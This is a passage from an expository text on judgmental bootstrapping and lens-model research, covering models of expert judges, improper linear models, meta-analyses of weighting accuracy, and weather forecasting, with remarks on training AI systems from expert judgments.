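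*A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (Dawes, 1971) found a similar pattern in the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Dawes fitted a formula to the admissions committee's decisions and compared it with the ratings faculty gave the students in 1969, after some time in the program. The faculty's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the committee's own ratings, 0.25 with the model's, and 0.21 with undergraduate grades alone. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) adds that the model reproduced the committee's decisions on 384 applicants fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The committee admitted nobody whom the model ranked in the lower 55 percent.

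The Oregon evidence is weaker than Goldberg's. The faculty rated 111 students, but the admissions committee's scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of them, according to his 1979 review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In a sample that small, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2. The study also left out everyone the committee had rejected, and the committee may have been right about many of them.

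A formula made from someone's decisions can be better than the person. Dawes's explanation is that the person may be "following valid principles but following them poorly". A committee member might weigh grades and test scores sensibly but be tired, have a headache, or have just read several unusually strong applications. These disturbances differ from one file to the next, so the regression averages them out. But it can't remove an error that depends on the cues. If a reviewer always lost patience with applicants from little-known colleges, the regression would treat the impatience as part of the reviewer's policy.

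### When a model is more accurate than its judge

The lens model equation shows when the replacement will help. Goldberg subtracted the judge's achievement from the accuracy of the model of the judge, which gives:

gain = G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Re²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by being inconsistent, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains from knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, matching (G) was 0.68, predictability (Re) was 0.46, consistency (Rs) was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 and the extra knowledge raised it by about 0.045, so the model was more accurate by roughly 0.03.

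If the judge is at all inconsistent, one can rearrange the equation to find how large C would have to be for the judge to win. The model is more accurate whenever

C < G · Re/√(1−Re²) · √((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

For the typical psychologist, the right-hand side is about 0.13, well above the actual C. An expert is more likely to beat the model when the recorded cues predict little or when the expert is already very consistent.

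Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, linked conditions of this kind to data from many studies. He concluded that models of judges would improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Kaufmann and Wittmann later found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks, which is consistent with this. His conclusion matters most where nobody has recorded the outcomes, because one could replace a judge with a model and expect an improvement without being able to check it.

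In 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the experts were more accurate than the models of them. In this 1976 study by Libby, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and the models of the officers about 72 percent. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so a few extreme firms could distort the regressions. When he rescaled the ratios and fitted the models again, 72 percent of the models were more accurate than their officers, compared with 23 percent before. The accuracy of a model therefore depends on whether its inputs are in a suitable form, as well as on the expert it models.

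Averaging several experts' ratings also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, higher than that of the typical model. Fitting a model to the averaged ratings lowered it to 0.33. The averaged ratings were already consistent (Rs was 0.89) and contained more of the psychologists' shared knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out (C was 0.13). By the condition above, a C of 0.09 would have been enough for the average to beat its model. This suggests that a developer with verdicts from many experts on the same cases should train an AI on the average verdict, without first reducing the experts to a list of weights.

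### Random and equal weights

We can't tell from Goldberg's comparison whether the psychologists' weights were any good, because any consistent formula might have done as well. Dawes saw that he could test this by comparing the model of the judge with an equally consistent formula with arbitrary weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he reported that such formulas were better than real judges, and he and Bernard Corrigan published a fuller version in 1974.

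They put all the cues in a task on a common scale and decided in advance which direction each one pointed, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. They then drew the size of each weight at random. They made 10,000 such formulas for each task and averaged their accuracy. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes's 1979 review gives these correlations with the criterion:

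| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
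| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

In the two studies of grades, graduate students used 10 measures, including test scores and peer ratings, to predict the grades of 90 other students. In the last study, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and color. The experimenters had set the values by multiplying these features in pairs, so the true rule was not a weighted sum. Models of the judges still did better than the judges.

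Random weights did better than the models of the judges in three rows and worse in two, so on these tasks the judges' own weights did no better on average than random ones. The random formulas had the same consistency, cues and cue directions as the models, and the improvement over the judges came from these. Armstrong reports that the researchers in the study of ellipses also asked people how much weight they put on each feature. A formula made from their answers was as accurate as one fitted to their judgments, at 0.89.

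Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row. One can think of the equal-weight formula as the average of a very large number of random ones. Averaging somewhat accurate predictions cancels part of their separate errors, which is also why the 29 psychologists' averaged predictions were more accurate than the typical psychologist's.

Equal weights beat regression on new cases in three of the four rows of Dawes's table that give both. Regressions overfit small samples, so Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting a regression over equal weights. Regression easily beat equal weights in Goldberg's study, which had 78 patients per cue, whereas the studies of grades had 9 students per cue. Training a model to predict outcomes is therefore better than using a simple rule only if the developer has data on enough outcomes.

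### A test on job candidates

Most of the judges in Dawes's table were students or volunteers. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the comparison with psychologists who assess managers for a living. They all had doctorates and had evaluated 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. After interviews, group discussions, tests and work exercises, they rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

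They also ran two simulations, 10,000 times each, that combined the seven ratings with random positive weights. One used the same random weights for every candidate in a sample. The other drew new weights for each candidate, which imitates an assessor with no stable policy.

| Sample | Assessors | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
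|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, 231 candidates | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Company B, 1980s, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Company B, 1990s, 421 candidates | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Using the same random weights for all candidates beat the assessors in 77 percent of the simulations at Company A, and in every simulation for both samples from Company B. Drawing new weights for each candidate cut the accuracy of the random formulas by about half. This shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy, although the simulation may exaggerate the effect. A candidate whose weights happened to be large could get a high total without good ratings, and a human assessor who changed policy between candidates would probably not make that mistake.

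At Company B, the assessors were only about as accurate as the formula with no stable policy. Yu and Kuncel take this as a sign that the assessors were very inconsistent, but other explanations are possible. Each assessor saw too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to analyze the assessors one by one. If some consistently favored leadership and others consistently favored judgment, the pooled results would look like inconsistency. The assessors may also have given weight to a résumé or a personal impression that predicted little. Under any of these explanations, adding up the assessors' own seven ratings would have been at least as accurate as asking for their conclusions.

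### The flat maximum

Suppose that two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The best formula for predicting some outcome is X + 2Y, but an expert uses 2X + Y, which reverses the cues' importance. Each formula has a variance of 1 + 4, or 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2, or 4, so the correlation between them is 4/5, or 0.80. The expert's weights therefore give 80 percent of the accuracy of the best weights, while equal weights (X + Y) give 95 percent.

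The loss is even smaller when the cues are positively correlated, as grades and test scores usually are. Someone who scores high on one cue then tends to score high on the other, so it matters less which one gets the larger weight. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the two formulas is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which is 0.93 when r is 0.5.

Decision researchers call this a *flat maximum*, because a formula's accuracy stays close to its maximum over a range of weights. Dawes traces the point to a 1938 paper by Wilks, and Wainer and several others worked on it again in the 1970s.

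The same formula gives lower correlations when cues conflict. At an r of −0.5, the correlation between the expert's formula and the best one drops to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero. Selection can make cues conflict. A university that admits people with either excellent grades or excellent test scores will have many students who are strong on one and weaker on the other, even if the two go together among applicants. The exact weights would then matter more for predicting which admitted students will do best.

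Weighting a cue in the wrong direction is much worse than giving it the wrong amount of weight. If the best formula is X + Y and the expert uses X − Y, the correlation between the two formulas is zero, whatever the correlation between the cues. With more cues, one wrong sign does less harm. If five uncorrelated cues matter equally and the expert reverses one, the expert's formula still has a correlation of 0.60 with the best one.

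Equal weights also do badly when one cue matters far more than the rest. If only one of five uncorrelated cues predicts the outcome, an equal-weight formula has a correlation of 0.45 with the best formula, because the other four cues add noise. Libby's loan officers may have had this problem. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone sorted 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

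With only a few cues, large errors in the weights are less likely to cancel out. An expert who uses 10X + Y when the best formula is X + 10Y has a matching of only 0.20 if the cues are uncorrelated. With a dozen overlapping cues, the weight on some cues can make up for too little weight on another that measures much the same thing.

Diagnosing neurosis and psychosis seems to be a task where choosing cues and their directions mattered but fine-tuning the weights did not. The psychologists' average matching was 0.68, lower than that of the expert above who had two cues backwards. An earlier formula of Goldberg's adds three of the 11 MMPI scores, including those for paranoia and schizophrenia, subtracts two others, and ignores the remaining six. It had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.34 for equal weights in Dawes's table and 0.46 for the best weights on all 11 scores.

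### Consistently wrong

Replacing an expert with a model does not help if the expert relies on the wrong cues. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A formula fitted to their ratings reproduced them closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the experts gave too much weight to ear length. In another study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03).

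Consistency can even make such an expert less accurate. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated thousands of conscripts' chances of success, and gave higher ratings to those who seemed independent. The researchers measured success by the absence of disciplinary offenses such as desertion, which one would not expect independence to prevent. Predictions from models of the interviewers had a correlation of 0.216 with this outcome, slightly below the 0.230 for the interviewers' own ratings. Armstrong similarly argues that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so a researcher with such a finding is better off if the reviewers are inconsistent.

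These cases also limit Dawes's more general claim that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. His advice is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The psychiatrists and the corn judges had trouble selecting information, and so did 16 sales managers who predicted which life insurance agents would succeed. Models of the managers were less accurate than an equal-weight formula whose cues came from a regression on actual outcomes, which suggests to Armstrong that the managers were not using the best cues.

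Dawes's favorite example is a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. In the mid-1970s, the police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had the ballistics experts rate every bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Since the policymakers could not agree on how to weight the three ratings, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet selected this way had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. There was no later outcome to check the choice against, so the case shows how to divide the work between experts and a formula,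 but not that the formula was accurate.

Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease does have such an outcome. Three pathologists judged slides from 193 patients, all of whom eventually died. A regression on their ratings of nine features predicted survival, but their overall severity ratings did not, and some of those ratings correlated with survival in the wrong direction.

Inconsistency does not explain this failure. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that replacing the pathologists with models of themselves would have changed their accuracy by −0.01, so the models were also close to useless. Since the features did predict survival, the pathologists' matching must have been near zero, meaning they weighted the wrong features or had some of the directions backwards. They may have been good judges of something else, because Einhorn asked them about severity, not how long a patient would live.

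The pathologists' conclusions were almost useless for predicting survival, and an AI trained to weigh the features as they did would have done no better. Their observations were still useful to copy, because an AI trained on survival times would have needed their nine ratings or some other way to read the slides. Similarly, an AI that predicts parole violations might need to infer from a file what a case manager would notice.

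## Which features of a task go with well-weighted cues

The pathologists' weights were almost useless for predicting survival, but the emergency doctors who diagnosed pneumonia used weights close to the best for their own patients. Karelaia and Hogarth combined five decades of lens-model studies to find out which features of a task go with good weights. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, with an average of 19 judges per task and almost 320,000 judgments in total. Their 2008 article covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

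In the working paper, achievement averaged 0.55, matching (G) 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Models of the judges would have averaged 0.64 in achievement. G is the share of the attainable accuracy that an AI would keep if it copied a judge's weights, so at the average G it would lose about a fifth.

A matching of 0.81 takes less skill than it may seem to. Suppose the cues are uncorrelated, everyone knows which direction each one points, and the best weights are random numbers between 0 and 1. A judge who weighted all the cues equally would have an average matching of about 0.92 with two cues and 0.87 with many. A judge who picked weights at random would still average about 0.84 and 0.75. In some laboratory tasks, though, people had to discover the directions for themselves, so this comparison understates their skill.

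The working paper's averages for different kinds of task are as follows:

| Kind of task or judge | Tasks | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Predictability (Re) | Achievement (ra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | 69 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Three cues | 90 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| More than three cues | 97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Cues do not overlap | 106 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
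| Some overlap | 78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| High overlap | 25 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Best weights are equal | 42 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Best weights differ moderately | 88 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| One cue dominates | 54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Field | 48 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Researchers give the cues | 211 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
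| Judges infer the cues | 40 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| No practice in the study | 67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Practice in the study | 186 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

### Many cues, overlapping cues and dominant cues

Matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. People applied their weights about as consistently in both, but the weights were worse when there were more cues. An AI that copied their weights would lose about 12 percent of the attainable accuracy with few cues and 29 percent with many.

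Some of this drop may be a statistical effect. Unless an experimenter has set the best weights in advance, researchers must estimate them, usually from the same cases that people judged. More cues add more chance error to the estimate, and even a judge with perfect weights would not match it exactly. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problems Castellan had raised earlier about interpreting G, but they note that most of their studies used only two or three cues.

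Matching was 0.89 in tasks without overlapping cues and 0.76 in tasks with a lot of overlap. This effect is harder to explain, because errors in the weights should do less damage when cues overlap. Part of the reason is that tasks with overlapping cues tend to have more cues. Only 15 percent of the tasks with more than three cues had no overlap, compared with 80 percent of the three-cue tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth held the number of cues and task predictability constant, overlap still went with lower matching, although the result was clearly significant by only one of their two methods. Overlap had no significant effect on achievement.

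They suspect that the lens model's regressions miss how people switch between cues. Brunswik thought that when cues overlap, people use whichever is available or clear. A doctor might judge how ill one patient is from a high temperature and another from a racing pulse. A regression gives this doctor a single weight for temperature and a single weight for pulse, and neither describes what the doctor does. An AI that learned those weights would copy an average of several strategies.

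People did best when all the cues mattered equally. Karelaia and Hogarth compare such tasks with ones in which each cue outweighs all the lesser cues combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Matching was 0.91 with equal weights and 0.80 with a dominant cue, and consistency was lower in the dominant-cue tasks too. As a result, people were least accurate in the dominant-cue tasks, even though the cues there predicted the criterion slightly better than usual.

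One explanation is that people expect every cue to matter and are slow to give up that expectation. Someone who weights three uncorrelated cues equally has a matching of 0.88 if the best weights are 4, 2 and 1, and 0.79 if they are 9, 3 and 1. The observed average of 0.80 could therefore come from people weighting cues too evenly, as Libby's loan officers may have done. A developer with a modest number of recorded outcomes can check for this by testing whether any single cue predicts them better than the expert does.

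### Real settings and inferred cues

Matching was lower in field studies (0.74) than in the laboratory (0.83), possibly because field tasks had more cues rather than because people weigh evidence worse in real life. Every field task had more than three cues, compared with only 24 percent of laboratory tasks. Among tasks with more than three cues, the difference in matching was no longer significant, and judges were more consistent in the field than in the laboratory (0.84 against 0.78).

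Karelaia and Hogarth also found no overlap between cues in 62 percent of the laboratory tasks they could classify, but some overlap in every field task. Most of the evidence for high matching therefore comes from tasks that look little like an expert's work. In the seven laboratory tasks with highly overlapping cues, average achievement was 0.36, compared with 0.61 in similar field tasks. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the difference suggests that people can handle overlapping cues better in a familiar setting.

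Overall, matching was about the same whether researchers gave people the cues or people had to find or read the cues themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, though, people who found or read the cues themselves had higher matching than people who were given them (0.80 against 0.67). They were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83) but more accurate (0.62 against 0.46).

People may weigh information better when it comes in the form they normally see. The studies can't establish this, because the tasks also differed in other ways, and only 27 of the tasks with more than three cues required people to infer the cues. But the possibility is a reason for caution when a developer measures an expert's weights with written case summaries, because the weights may describe how the expert reads a summary, and the same expert may do better with a real patient or applicant.

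### Practice and feedback

Judges weighted cues better in studies that let them practice (0.85) than in studies that didn't (0.70, or 0.63 in the published article). The tasks with practice were also more predictable, but practice still went with better weighting when Karelaia and Hogarth accounted for predictability.

They measured improvement as the change in G·Rs between a person's first and last block of trials. This product is the accuracy that someone's weights and consistency would give if the cues predicted the criterion perfectly. It rose by 0.20 on average, from 0.51, over about 100 trials. What people could learn from depended on the feedback:

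- Outcome feedback tells people what the right answer was after each case. The average improvement in tasks with this feedback was 0.17.
- Cognitive feedback shows people the weights they have been using. The average improvement was 0.25.
- Task information tells people how the cues relate to the criterion, for example by giving them the best weights. The average improvement was 0.35.

Without any feedback, people improved by 0.28, though this average comes from only ten tasks. One can't compare these averages directly, because the groups started from different levels and some people received more than one type of feedback. After adjusting for these differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found a reliable benefit only from task information, which added about 0.1 to G·Rs. They found no such benefit for achievement itself, so even this result is somewhat uncertain.

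People learn so little from being told the right answer because a single outcome contains little information about how to weight the cues. If a patient with a fever and a fast pulse turns out not to have pneumonia, either cue may deserve less weight, or the case may be an exception. To find out, a person has to keep track of many cases at once. Earlier experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks with two cues but not in complex, uncertain ones, where it can interfere with learning.

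The weakness of outcome feedback is a reason to doubt the weights of experts who have learned only from case-by-case outcomes, however many years they have worked. The same concern does not apply to training an AI on outcomes, because a regression can easily handle many cases.

Practice seems to matter most when cues overlap. In tasks with high overlap, average G·Rs was 0.46 without practice and 0.83 with it. In tasks without overlap, the averages were almost the same (0.72 and 0.73). These were different tasks with different people, and the high-overlap groups had only about a dozen each. Still, real cues usually overlap, so an expert's practice on a particular kind of case may matter more than the laboratory average suggests.

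### Noise lowers accuracy but not matching

Across the tasks in the working paper, matching had almost no correlation with predictability (−0.01), even though it is hard to see what each cue is worth in a noisy environment. Consistency had almost none either (0.08). Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that people can use cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones.

Noise still limits how accurate anyone can be. If we ignore C, a judge whose matching and consistency are both 0.8 has an achievement of 0.58 when predictability is 0.9 and 0.19 when it is 0.3. An AI that copied the judge's weights would reach 0.72 in the predictable task and 0.24 in the noisy one, while the best weighted sum would reach 0.90 and 0.30. Copying loses a fifth of the attainable accuracy in both tasks, but that is a loss of 0.18 in the predictable task and only 0.06 in the noisy one.

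Noise also makes it harder to find better weights than the expert's. Suppose a developer has 100 recorded outcomes and five uncorrelated cues. If predictability is 0.8, the weights from a regression on the outcomes will have a matching of about 0.99 with the true best weights. If predictability is 0.3, their matching will be only about 0.8, no better than the average judge's, though 1,000 outcomes would raise it to about 0.98. So in a noisy task with few recorded outcomes, an AI that copies a good expert's weights can be as accurate as one trained on outcomes.

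The finding that noise and matching are uncorrelated comes mostly from laboratory tasks, where the experimenter can choose how much noise to add. In field studies, judges were clearly more consistent on more predictable tasks (correlation 0.52). Matching also rose slightly with predictability (0.22), but with only 45 field tasks this could be due to chance.

Each figure in the analysis is also an average over all the people who did a task, and patterns among averages need not hold for individuals. In 1950, Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were on average less literate than other residents. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, tasks with high matching also tended to have high consistency (a correlation of 0.42). But the most consistent doctor in a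 hospital may not have the best weights, so consistency is not a safe way to choose which expert to copy.

### Experts and novices

Experts had lower average matching than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but the two groups mostly did different tasks, so the gap does not show that expertise makes people weigh evidence worse. The experts' tasks were less predictable, and their C, which reflects knowledge outside the weighted sum, was much higher (0.17 against 0.03). When Karelaia and Hogarth held predictability and C constant, the difference in matching was no longer significant. Achievement did not differ significantly either, but the experts were more consistent.

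This adjustment may hide part of what experts know. It treats C as a feature of the task, but C also depends on the judge, so holding it constant removes any advantage experts get from noticing more than novices. The analysis therefore shows only that expertise did not improve the weights people gave to recorded cues.

The lens model equation implies that experts with these average values lose about 0.09 in accuracy through inconsistency and gain about 0.06 from knowledge outside the weighted sum. These effects nearly cancel, so a model of the expert is hardly more accurate than the expert. In the working paper, such models improved accuracy by an average of 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices.

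The experts' models had an average accuracy of 0.51, while the best weighted sums reached 0.74. Overfitting probably exaggerates that gap somewhat. Even so, these experts' main problem was how they weighted the cues, and being more consistent would not have fixed it.

A model of the judge also gained more when researchers supplied the cues, when the cues overlapped little, and when the environment was more predictable than the judge. These conditions are common in laboratory experiments.

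### Differences between professions

Kaufmann and colleagues objected in 2013 that this comparison of experts and novices did not take their fields into account. They collected 31 studies with 49 tasks, leaving out any in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, because managers and doctors often get little reliable feedback at work. Their averages for experts, corrected only for differences in sample size, were:

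| Field | Tasks | Matching (G) | Predictability (Re) | Achievement (ra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Business | 6 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Education | 2 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Psychology | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Weather | 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The education figures come from 20 teachers who saw five cues about each of 118 kindergarten children and predicted how well each child would do on two end-of-year reading tests. An AI that copied the teachers' weights would have an accuracy of about 0.61, compared with 0.68 for the best weighted sum. A developer would lose little accuracy by using the teachers' weights in this case.

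The figures that make psychology look like the opposite case are less reliable than they seem. In three of the four tasks, the experts predicted violence by 33 to 40 prison inmates or psychiatric patients, and the researchers recorded 17 to 19 cues. A regression with 19 worthless cues and 40 cases should produce a predictability of about 0.70 by chance. If the researchers put all the cues into their regressions, much of the 0.80 in the table is probably chance, and the "best" weights are partly random, so no expert could match them.

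The experts' achievement of 0.10 does not depend on any regression, so they did predict badly. But we can't tell from the table whether they weighted useful cues badly or had almost no useful cues. A developer would need outcomes for many more patients to find out.

In their larger 2016 analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann compared judges with models of those judges on 52 tasks to see where the models improved accuracy most. The models were more accurate on 42 of the tasks. The average gain was 0.14 in psychology, 0.11 in education, 0.02 in business and zero in medicine. But the margins of error were wide, and Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depended on the field.

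They nevertheless single out psychology as a promising place to use such models. That recommendation depends almost entirely on one study, in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale and a psychology exam. Two of its four tasks showed gains of 0.73 and 0.67, far above anything else in the collection. Without this study, the average gain in psychology is about 0.02.

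The type of criterion may matter more. The average gain was 0.08 in tasks with an objective criterion, such as whether a company went bankrupt, 0.07 where the criterion was a test score, and 0.03 where it was subjective, such as another doctor's opinion. This surprised Kaufmann and Wittmann, who thought that people would get clearer feedback in tasks with objective answers and so need a model less. A possible reason is that two doctors share habits and knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out, so a model of one doctor would agree less with the other even if it predicted the facts better.

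If so, a developer who tests a model of an expert against a second expert's verdicts will underestimate the model. But only four tasks had a subjective criterion, and their gains ranged from −0.05 to 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Like Karelaia and Hogarth, Kaufmann and Wittmann found a larger gain for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03). They then repeated the analysis on a subset of studies, correcting for measurement error. This correction estimates how strong the correlations would be if people gave the same answer to the same case every time and the criterion contained no error. The gain now seemed larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). Kaufmann and Wittmann concluded that the evidence on expertise was inconsistent.

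The reversal appears to be a labeling mistake. The corrected values come from the 2013 analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues, so readers can redo the calculation. For experts, multiplying matching (0.71) by predictability (0.76) gives 0.54, and subtracting achievement (0.37) leaves 0.17, which is the figure in the novices' column. The same calculation for students gives 0.22, the figure in the experts' column. In every field that has both groups, the uncorrected gains in the same table also fit only if the columns are swapped.

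Another problem is that the calculation subtracts the judges' uncorrected achievement from the corrected accuracy of their models. Using corrected values for both reduces the gain to about 0.07 for experts and 0.16 for novices. The two meta-analyses therefore agree that the gain is larger for models of novices than for models of experts, although they draw on many of the same studies.

Neither meta-analysis can show whether expertise itself causes this difference, because experts and novices rarely judged the same cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only one study that gave both groups the same tasks. In that study, two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall, and replacing the forecasters with models of their own judgments did not improve accuracy in any of the four tasks.

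## Weather forecasting: valid cues and prompt feedback

In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart et al. (1997) found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately and largely agreed with one another. The forecasters did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear regression. They had little to gain from a model of their own judgment, because they were already using their information almost as well as anyone could.

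An expert who matches the best weighted sum has an achievement equal to the predictability (Re). If C were zero, that would require perfect weights and perfect consistency. People are never perfectly consistent, so these forecasters probably also knew things that the regression left out. The weather averages that Kaufmann and colleagues calculated fit this explanation. An AI that copied the forecasters' weights would have an accuracy of about 0.63 (0.92 × 0.69), compared with 0.65 for the forecasters themselves and 0.69 for the best weighted sum.

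Rain is harder to predict than temperature, and Stewart et al. could use the differences between the two tasks to predict how the forecasts would differ. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. For a developer who wants to copy a weather forecaster, the choice of what to forecast therefore matters more for accuracy than the choice of forecaster.

Accuracy also falls when the same people forecast the same quantity further ahead. *An Update on Trends in Skill of Daily Forecasts* covers forecasts made at the State University of New York at Albany between 1977 and 1982, and measures skill as the improvement over a forecast based only on the local climate. For the daily minimum temperature, skill was 57 percent one day ahead, 41 at two days, 26 at three and 15 at four. These figures are for the average of all the forecasters' predictions. Averaging cancels much of their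 individual inconsistency, so most of the decline must come from the task becoming harder.

Stewart et al. attribute the forecasters' accuracy partly to high-quality information and partly to "guidance" from a computer model. The guidance complicates any claim about human skill, because if one cue already combines most of the others well, a person can match the best weights just by following it, and several people who follow it will agree. But the forecasters were more accurate than the operational model, so they can't have just repeated its output.

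### Calibration

Researchers check whether a forecaster's probabilities are right by measuring *calibration*, which a correlation doesn't show. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' rain probabilities came close to this standard.

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a similar check every year. Its forecasters estimate the probability, in steps of 10 percent, that a tropical cyclone will form in each area of disturbed weather. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared 664 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 with what happened. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though storms formed slightly more often than forecast when the stated chance was 70 to 90 percent. The seven-day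 probabilities were too low when the stated chance was 10 to 30 percent. In the eastern Pacific, the seven-day probabilities were too low across most of the scale.

The lower predictability of the seven-day task doesn't by itself explain the bias, because someone who knew nothing about a particular storm could still be calibrated by always giving the base rate. Lack of practice may partly explain the bias, because the center extended these outlooks from five days to seven only in 2023.

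### When expertise develops

By the early 1990s, some psychological research had found experts barely better than novices, while other research had found them remarkably good. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that these findings seemed to conflict because the researchers had studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts in subjects such as physics.

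According to Shanteau, experts do better when problems are predictable and repetitive, when they get feedback, when they can break a problem into parts, and when decision aids are common. They also do better when they judge things rather than behavior, and when what they judge stays the same. He lists weather forecasters among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those who perform poorly. But the weather changes constantly, so experts can perform well without at least one of these features.

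In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied professionals with good intuition, reduced the list to two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things people can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have had enough opportunity to learn them. They cite chess masters, who can recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. On this account, intuition is recognition, and people can learn to recognize only patterns that recur.

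Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, state the second condition more strictly, requiring feedback that is immediate and accurate. Their definition of expertise also includes superior, reproducible performance. Some researchers instead identify experts by reputation and study how their reasoning differs from novices'. Larrick and Feiler see a danger in treating a type of reasoning as the standard, and the same danger applies when developers grade an AI on whether it reasons like an expert.

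Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments from *wicked* ones. His example of a wicked one involves an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. He got prompt, accurate feedback but learned the wrong lesson from it. In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer defined the terms by comparing the situation in which someone learns with the one in which they apply the lesson. An environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they don't, for example because the learner saw only some of the cases or because the world has since changed.

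Daily weather forecasting is very kind by this definition. The forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, and the forecast does not affect the rain.

### Stock picking

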